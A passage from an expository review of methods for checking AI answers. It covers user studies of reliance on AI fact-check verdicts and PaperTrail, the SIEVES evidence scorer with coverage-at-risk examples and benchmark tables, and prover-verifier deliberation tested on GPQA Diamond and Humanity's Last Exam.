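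One likely reason is that Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same page as the AI's verdict. Their participants checked eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. The AI based each verdict on the claim and the two documents, so participants could see all the text it had been given, as with a hard bottleneck. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. They used 39% of the wrong verdicts when they saw an explanation of the verdict, 32% when they saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and 36% when they saw neither. The type of explanation had no significant effect on reliance. But explanations did reduce how much people read. People opened all the documents 83% of the time without an explanation, compared with 57% and 55% in the two explanation groups.

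Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the AI successfully whatever explanation they saw. Their design can't show that the evidence helped, because every group had the documents. Participants who chose to do more research may also have felt unsure without finding the mistake.

The documents didn't name their sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of reliability. So people may judge whether a passage supports an answer but have little basis for trusting the passage. Fok and Weld's exception for factual questions holds only if the source is trustworthy.

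Making people more sceptical may not change what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that splits a chatbot's answers and the source papers into separate claims. It marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support, and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. Showing omissions addresses a problem that quoting alone cannot fix. In the trial example, such a tool could point the reader to sentence 5.

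The participants were 26 researchers at NASA. Each edited two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration, once with PaperTrail and once with a chatbot that linked its answers to source passages. Average trust in the language model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale with PaperTrail. The amount of editing didn't change significantly. The researchers measured reliance as

reliance = 1 − (word edits / number of words in the longer text)

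so a score of 1 means that the participant left the draft alone. The score was 0.73 with the ordinary chatbot and 0.75 with PaperTrail, after the researchers reduced words to their basic forms and dropped common ones.

This measure counts a corrected error and a change of style the same way, and the results don't separate passages where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. PaperTrail also annotated the chatbot's answers, while the researchers measured edits to a separate draft. Participants would have had to apply their doubts about the answers to the draft, with a target of about 20 minutes per task. They also rated PaperTrail as less usable, which Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest may have left them less time for editing.

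### Scoring the evidence automatically

A scorer can read all the evidence every time and withhold an answer when the evidence looks weak. Researchers often measure such systems by *coverage at risk*, the largest share of questions a system can answer while keeping its error rate on those answers below a chosen limit.

Suppose a scorer ranks ten answers from most to least trustworthy, and in that order they are right, right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. With an error limit of 20%, the system can give the top six answers, since one error in six is 17%. Adding the seventh would raise the error rate to 29%, and the rate stays above the limit for the remaining answers. Coverage at 20% risk is therefore 60%. A perfect scorer would put all six right answers first, which would raise coverage to 70%. Coverage would also rise if the answerer got more questions right,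 so a gain in coverage doesn't necessarily mean the scorer has improved.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, apply this idea to models that zoom in on images. Their scorer is a small model with 4 billion parameters. It receives the question, the full image, the crops, the written reasoning and the answer, and outputs three scores between 0 and 1:

- *Correctness* estimates whether the answer is right.
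- *Location* estimates whether the crops cover the relevant part of the image. In training, this label is 1 if they cover at least 75% of the marked area on average, and 0 otherwise.
- *Coherence* estimates whether the answer fits the crops. Another model supplies this label in training, and it is always 0 when the location is wrong.

The final score is

0.6 × correctness + 0.3 × location + 0.1 × coherence

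Suppose two answers both have a correctness score of 0.8. One has good crops, which score 0.9 for both location and coherence, so its combined score is 0.84. The other has poor crops, which score 0.2 for location and 0.1 for coherence, so its combined score is 0.55. A system with a threshold of 0.7 would give only the answer with good crops.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained the scorer on answers from Pixel-Reasoner, then used it unchanged on OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both since replaced by newer models. The table shows coverage at a fixed error limit for, in order, a plain scorer without the zoom tool, a plain scorer with it, and SIEVES with it. The plain scorer is the same small model trained only to predict correctness. All figures are percentages.

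| Benchmark | Error limit | Pixel-Reasoner | o3 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench | 5 | 2.3 / 1.4 / 9.7 | 0.1 / 0.0 / 23.1 | 8.8 / 40.7 / 95.0 |
| HR-Bench-8k | 1 | 0.9 / 0.0 / 2.3 | 0.3 / 1.0 / 8.0 | 5.8 / 4.5 / 14.4 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 5 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 4.0 | 1.1 / 0.1 / 1.7 | 5.1 / 1.2 / 12.2 |
| VizWiz | 20 | 1.6 / 0.1 / 7.6 | 6.3 / 0.0 / 11.7 | 3.8 / 0.0 / 8.1 |
| AdVQA | 10 | 0.0 / 0.2 / 2.8 | 0.0 / 3.8 / 8.2 | 15.0 / 32.5 / 33.3 |

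With the zoom tool, SIEVES and the plain scorer rate the same answers, so any difference between them comes from scoring the evidence. SIEVES did better in all 15 cases, but most of its coverage figures are still low. Figures at strict limits can also be unstable, because a few wrong answers near the top of the ranking can reduce coverage to almost nothing.

### Where the gain comes from

Coverage averaged over seven error limits, from 1% to 30%, is a steadier measure. For o3, the average of this measure across the five benchmarks is 18.3% for the plain scorer without zoom, 35.3% for the plain scorer with zoom, and 41.0% for SIEVES. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came with the zoom tool, which also raised o3's accuracy by about six points. Scoring the evidence accounts for the remaining 5.7 points of coverage.

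The pattern reverses for Pixel-Reasoner, whose accuracy hardly changed when it could zoom. Its average coverage was 22.9% without zoom, 24.1% with zoom and 27.0% with SIEVES, so the gain was much smaller and most of it came from scoring the evidence. For Gemini 3 Pro, coverage was 47.4% without zoom, 49.5% with zoom and 53.4% with SIEVES.

The comparison with and without zoom comes closer to testing staging than any of the user studies, because it varies whether the answerer gathers visible evidence before answering. But zooming also changes the answers, and no version answered first and cropped afterwards, so the comparison cannot show whether the order matters.

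SIEVES does not always have the highest average coverage. On HR-Bench-8k with Pixel-Reasoner, the plain scorer with zoom had higher coverage than SIEVES, at 42.7% against 41.1%. On MME-RealWorld-Lite with Gemini 3 Pro, the plain scorer without zoom had the highest coverage, at 34.7% against 32.3% for SIEVES.

More exceptions appear under another measure, the error rate averaged over every level of coverage, where lower is better. The plain scorer with zoom beat SIEVES on HR-Bench-8k with both Pixel-Reasoner (17.4 against 18.1) and Gemini 3 Pro (3.5 against 4.4). SIEVES also did slightly worse than the plain scorer without zoom on MME-RealWorld-Lite with Pixel-Reasoner, and slightly worse than an untrained model asked to judge the answers on V* Bench with Gemini 3 Pro.

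Coverage at risk also uses the correct answers to set the threshold, and a real user doesn't have those. Rodriguez and Rohrbach therefore ran another test with a fixed threshold chosen on separate data. Each right answer earned one point, each wrong answer lost two, and each abstention scored zero. With o3's answers, SIEVES averaged 12.2 points per 100 questions and the plain scorer 6.6.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the location score. On Pixel-Reasoner's answers, a scorer that combined only correctness and location had 27.0% average coverage, the same as the full version. The coherence score is the closest to a measure of support because it rates whether the crop fits the answer, but it added almost nothing here. This may be partly because its training label already depends on location.

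The location score predicts errors, which agrees with Elbakian and Carton's finding that wrong answers about trial reports tended to have worse quotations. The score doesn't show that the answer came from the crop, since swapping Pixel-Reasoner's crops hardly changed its accuracy in the tests described earlier. A well-placed crop may only mean that the model understood the question. Text has a similar problem, since entailment checkers couldn't reliably flag answers that came from the model's memory.

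Agreement between repeated answers also helps identify errors. Across the answerers tested on V* Bench, SIEVES covered 42.6% of questions at a 5% error limit. Asking each question five times and measuring agreement covered 59.4%, but took about five times as much computation. Using SIEVES to weight the five answers raised coverage to 69.2%, so evidence seems to contain information about errors that agreement alone misses.

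### Questioning an answer after the model has chosen it

*Trust but Verify* uses an answer-first method called prover-verifier deliberation. One model, the prover, chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and defends it with a short argument and three to five claims that can be checked separately. In each round, a second model, the scorer, accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim, and the prover may change its answer in response. The system treats an answer as reliable only if the scorer accepts it and the prover never changed it.

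The main test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the scorer. The system marked 77% of its answers as reliable, and 84.2% of those were right, compared with 52.2% of the rest. When the scorer had to challenge the prover at least once, the system marked 65% of its answers as reliable, and 89.9% of those were right.

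Sampling eight answers and trusting them only when all eight agreed did better than the stricter version of deliberation. It covered 72% of questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. Deliberation used fewer model calls, though, with about three per question for the basic version and six for the stricter one, compared with eight for sampling.

The two methods catch different mistakes. Eight samples gave the same wrong answer on 12 questions, and the stricter version of deliberation did not mark its own answer as reliable on eight of those questions. Both methods indicated confidence on 54% of questions, and 96.3% of those answers were right. A user who needs few errors and can accept many abstentions would do better with both methods than with either alone.

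Keeping the scorer separate also seems to help. When Sonnet was used for both roles in a single call, 83.9% of the answers it marked as reliable were right, about the same as with Haiku in the basic version. But 70.3% of the other answers were also right, so its verdicts were much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that breaking an argument into claims is a weak check if the same model scores them.

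With a weak scorer, answers marked as reliable can be right less often than the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, only 15.2% of the answers that Sonnet and Haiku marked as reliable were right, about seven percentage points lower than for the rest. The paper attributes this to Haiku challenging claims it partly understood and accepting those it couldn't evaluate. With GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the scorer, 59.0% of the answers marked as reliable were right, compared with 31.0% of the rest. But on engineering questions, this pair's marked answers were also right less often than the rest (31.2% compared with 55.6%), although there were only 25 such questions.

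*Trust but Verify* describes such a reversal as a warning that doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but calculating the difference between accepted and rejected answers requires knowing which ones are right. A hospital would therefore have to test its scorer on trial reports with known answers before relying on it for new reports.
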